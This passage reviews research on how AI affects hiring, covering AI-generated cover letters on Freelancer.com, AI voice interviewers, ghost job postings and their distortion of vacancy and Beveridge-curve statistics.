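In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some members a button that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications to about 114,000 web-programming and marketing jobs in 2023. They measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by comparing its distinctive words with those in the job post.

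Before the tool arrived, employers were more likely to contact applicants with well-tailored letters. Afterwards, the link between tailoring and being contacted was 52% weaker, and tailoring no longer had a detectable link to job offers. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they seem to have discounted letters in general. Even for letters written without the tool, the link between tailoring and being contacted weakened by 36%.

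OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool came out, so some of the other letters may have been written with ChatGPT. The 52% is therefore better read as the effect of AI writing in general than of this tool alone.

Employers instead gave about 22% more weight to an applicant's reputation score, which summarises reviews of past work. The share of jobs that led to a hire didn't change, and neither did wages.

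Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs with bids of $30 to $250 on the same site. Before language models, a letter one standard deviation more customised than average improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Customised letters also predicted who would complete the job. Both relationships weakened sharply or disappeared once AI writing became common.

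Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from cover letters. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but hires per posted job fell by only 1.5%.

If matching efficiency fell by 1.5% in the baseline labour market from the theory section, with tightness unchanged, the job-finding rate would drop from 25% to 24.6% and unemployment would rise by less than 0.1 percentage points. AI letters therefore seem to affect who gets hired much more than how many people get hired.

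The two studies leave it unclear how well employers can hire without cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that the share of jobs completed successfully stayed about the same, which suggests that reviews of past work made up for much of the lost information. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability. Their simulation also removes all the information in letters, whereas employers on the site still paid some attention to them.

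Beginners have no reviews, and if employers elsewhere also start relying on work history, they may hire fewer young people for jobs where written applications matter. Many of those are desk jobs with high AI exposure. Payroll records would then show young workers falling behind in exposed occupations even though AI had not taken over their work. Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that established workers gain at the expense of newcomers, but their data can't show whether this explains any of the national gap.

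### Letters for ordinary jobs

In *Labor Market Signals* (2025), the Dutch researchers Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues asked 137 students near graduation to apply for permanent entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Some could use ChatGPT for their letters. Recruiters who didn't know this rated the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher, but were no more likely to want to interview those applicants. ChatGPT had mainly improved the openings and closings, while the recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation.

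The sample is too small to show that ChatGPT makes no difference to interview chances. Recruiters rated 28% of the applications written without ChatGPT as having a high chance of an interview. For applications written with ChatGPT, the data are compatible with a share anywhere from roughly 14% to 48%.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying AI-assisted letters. When told which letters involved AI, the recruiters gave higher ratings to strong letters written without it.

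The team also used a model to estimate how much less productive matches become when applicants use AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimated a loss of up to 6% in the March 2025 draft but later reduced it to 0.8%. The experiments were the same in both versions, so the estimate depends heavily on the model. In the Netherlands, 80% of firms still use letters to screen applicants, according to Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues (2026), in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker*.

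Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) ran an earlier trial with nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market, reported in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*. Job seekers who received algorithmic help with writing their resumes were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Wiles and colleagues argue that clearer writing helps employers recognise ability.

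In the 2021 trial, the software suggested corrections to text that people had already written. Correcting a programmer's spelling makes real experience easier to see, whereas a language model can write a convincing letter for someone with little experience.

The 8% is also a comparison between job seekers with and without help. If an employer wants one programmer, helping one applicant can mean that another isn't hired. The result therefore doesn't show that writing-assistance software increases total hiring, and it doesn't conflict with the steady hiring rate on Freelancer.com.

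### AI interviewers

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested AI at a later stage of hiring. A recruitment company randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a person or with an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. The experiment covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, with 70,884 applications, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

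Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The people hired were no less productive. Jabarian and Henkel found that the AI interviews were more consistent and gathered more information relevant to the hiring decision.

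eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of AI interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

This is good evidence that AI can help recruiters find suitable people, at least for one kind of job. It is weaker evidence that AI raises the number of hires per vacancy, because the experiment randomised applicants, not vacancies. A call centre that needs 100 workers might still hire 100 after switching to AI interviews, but find them among fewer applicants.

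A follow-up by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used a third group from the same trial, whose members could choose their interviewer, and nearly four in five chose AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that this choice reveals something about an applicant's confidence and ability. When firms in the researchers' model use this information, they hire better matches and stronger applicants gain, while weaker applicants do worse than under random assignment. When firms ignore it, they hire more people, including more poor matches.

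AI can also discourage people from applying. In *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, an experiment with 4,562 job seekers, participation was about a quarter lower when people learned that AI would do the matching. This effect could matter where the law requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring. Ontario has required this of employers with at least 25 staff since January 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario*, the share of postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. Researchers who use such mentions to measure AI adoption would wrongly infer a surge in adoption.

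### Job posts with no job behind them

A "ghost job" is an advertised job that the employer doesn't intend to fill. Evidence on how common ghost jobs are is poor, because nobody can observe an employer's intentions directly.

*Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) comes closest to measuring ghost jobs. It uses a language model to look for signs of them in people's accounts of job interviews on the website Glassdoor, and estimates that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs. That estimate could be too low, because people who apply for a job that doesn't exist often never get an interview, or too high, because applicants can mistake an ordinary rejection for a sham.

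The paper also quotes Revelio Labs' chief economist, who said that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024. These figures count every posting that led to no hire, whatever the employer intended, so they include postings from employers who wanted to hire and failed, or whose budget was cut.

Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 survey by a career site in which 40% of employers admitted advertising at least one ghost job that year, meaning a job they didn't intend to fill. This doesn't show that 40% of postings are ghost jobs, because the survey counts an employer with one such advertisement among 500 the same as an employer whose advertisements are all fake.

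The claim that one in three US job listings never leads to a hire has an even weaker basis. In *The Ghost Job Economy*, written for a company that sells résumé tools, Escalera (2025) derived it from the official vacancy survey. Allwork.Space (2025) gives the calculation: employers had 7.4 million openings in June 2025 and made 5.2 million hires, so 2.2 million openings, or 30%, supposedly never led to a hire.

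This calculation subtracts a month's hires from the openings on a single day. At 5.2 million hires a month, all 7.4 million openings could be real and take about six weeks to fill on average. The same method would give restaurants and hotels a negative number of ghost jobs in July 2026, since they made 1.09 hires per vacancy. US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) repeated the 2.2 million figure in a letter asking the Bureau of Labor Statistics whether it had studied how ghost jobs affect its data.

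### How empty vacancies can hide a fall in demand

Ghost jobs can mislead researchers just by becoming more common, even if they are still rare. In the invented occupation below, 1,000 real vacancies lead to 700 hires a month. The number of job seekers and the true matching efficiency stay the same, and hires depend on the square root of real vacancies.

| What happens | Real vacancies | Recorded vacancies | Hires | Hires per recorded vacancy | Measured matching efficiency |
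|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | – |
| Easier posting adds 100 empty vacancies | 1,000 | 1,100 | 700 | 0.64 | −5% |
| Firms withdraw 100 real vacancies | 900 | 900 | 664 | 0.74 | No change |
| Both happen | 900 | 1,000 | 664 | 0.66 | −5% |

If easier posting raises vacancies by 10% without adding any hires, the vacancy yield falls by 9% (1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.91). Measured matching efficiency falls by less, because economists expect a somewhat lower yield when there are more vacancies. Workers and jobs then seem harder to match, although nothing has changed for job seekers.

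If firms also withdraw 100 real vacancies, recorded vacancies stay at 1,000 even though demand for workers has dropped by a tenth. Counting hires as well as vacancies would at least show that something is wrong, but an economist would attribute the 36 missing hires to poorer matching.

Comparisons between occupations have the same weakness. Suppose postings for office jobs have fallen by 12% relative to other postings, but AI drafts have added 5% to office postings and nothing to the rest. Demand for office workers has then fallen by about 16% relative to demand for other workers. The posting studies could therefore understate displacement if AI drafts have added more postings that don't reflect real demand in exposed occupations than in others.

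### The claim that automated screening shifted the Beveridge curve

Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, argues that screening software has helped push the US Beveridge curve outward since the early 2020s by rejecting qualified people before a human sees their applications. The paper's own data are 1,000 invented pairs of résumés and jobs. Software that looked for exact keywords rejected 239 of the 500 qualified candidates, often because they had used a synonym. Software that compared meanings rejected 51, though it let through more unqualified people.

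Fofanah says the simulation doesn't measure how often this happens in the economy. Even if real software made as many mistakes, most vacancies might still be filled. If the software had a 48% chance of rejecting each qualified applicant, and its errors were independent, it would reject everyone qualified for a vacancy 23% of the time when there were two such applicants, and less than 0.1% of the time when there were ten. The mistakes would hurt the people rejected in either case, but would reduce hiring mainly where qualified applicants are scarce.

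Exact keyword matching is also an old technique. In Fofanah's simulation, replacing it with a language-based AI model reduces wrongful rejections, so newer AI might improve matching, though this isn't certain in practice. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) finds that AI screeners favour AI-written résumés, which would give applicants who use AI an advantage unrelated to their ability.

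The US curve in late 2026 was also at most slightly further out than in the 2010s, so there is little recent shift to explain. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* instead attributes the curve's instability over about fifteen years to ghost jobs. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and the post-pandemic wave of job-switching explains part of the instability.

### From freelance websites to official surveys

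The 19% rise in job posts probably doesn't appear in official vacancy counts. Under the US survey's definition, a firm that advertises just to see who is available shouldn't report a vacancy. Databases of online postings include such advertisements, so their counts are more likely to be inflated.

The employers in the experiment were also unusual. Without AI, only 25% of first-time users who began a post published it, compared with 92% of employers who had posted before. Even if AI led the experienced employers to publish every post they began, they would publish only 9% more posts. Writing the advertisement is also a small part of the cost of recruiting a permanent employee. The 2024 draft cites an estimate that hiring a skilled worker costs 10 to 17 weeks of wages, so saving a few minutes should rarely change a firm's decision to recruit.

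The findings on applications may carry over better to ordinary labour markets. According to the 2023 draft of the writing-assistance study, online labour markets follow the same steps as ordinary ones, from job post to application to interview. Cui and colleagues think the loss of information could be worse elsewhere, because ordinary employers rarely have a page of reviews for each applicant. Freelancer.com also limits how many applications a member can send. Without a limit, applicants using AI can flood employers, and Cui and colleagues cite a 45% rise in applications on LinkedIn in a year.

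A surge in applications could raise the official vacancy count even if every advertised job is real. If employers take 10% longer to fill each job because they have more applicants to sort through, but make the same number of hires, about 10% more vacancies will be open on the day of the count.

US data are consistent with an effect of this kind. Under the square-root matching function, the changes in vacancies and unemployment between January 2023 and January 2026 should have raised hires per vacancy from 0.62 to about 0.83. The actual figure was 0.77, roughly 8% less. For empty or slow-to-fill vacancies to explain the whole shortfall, they would have had to add about 18% to total vacancies.

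A simpler explanation is that fewer employed people were looking for new jobs. *Decomposing Shifts in the Beveridge Curve* finds that much of the apparent change in matching efficiency in standard models is a change in how many people are searching for work, including people who already have jobs or are outside the labour force.
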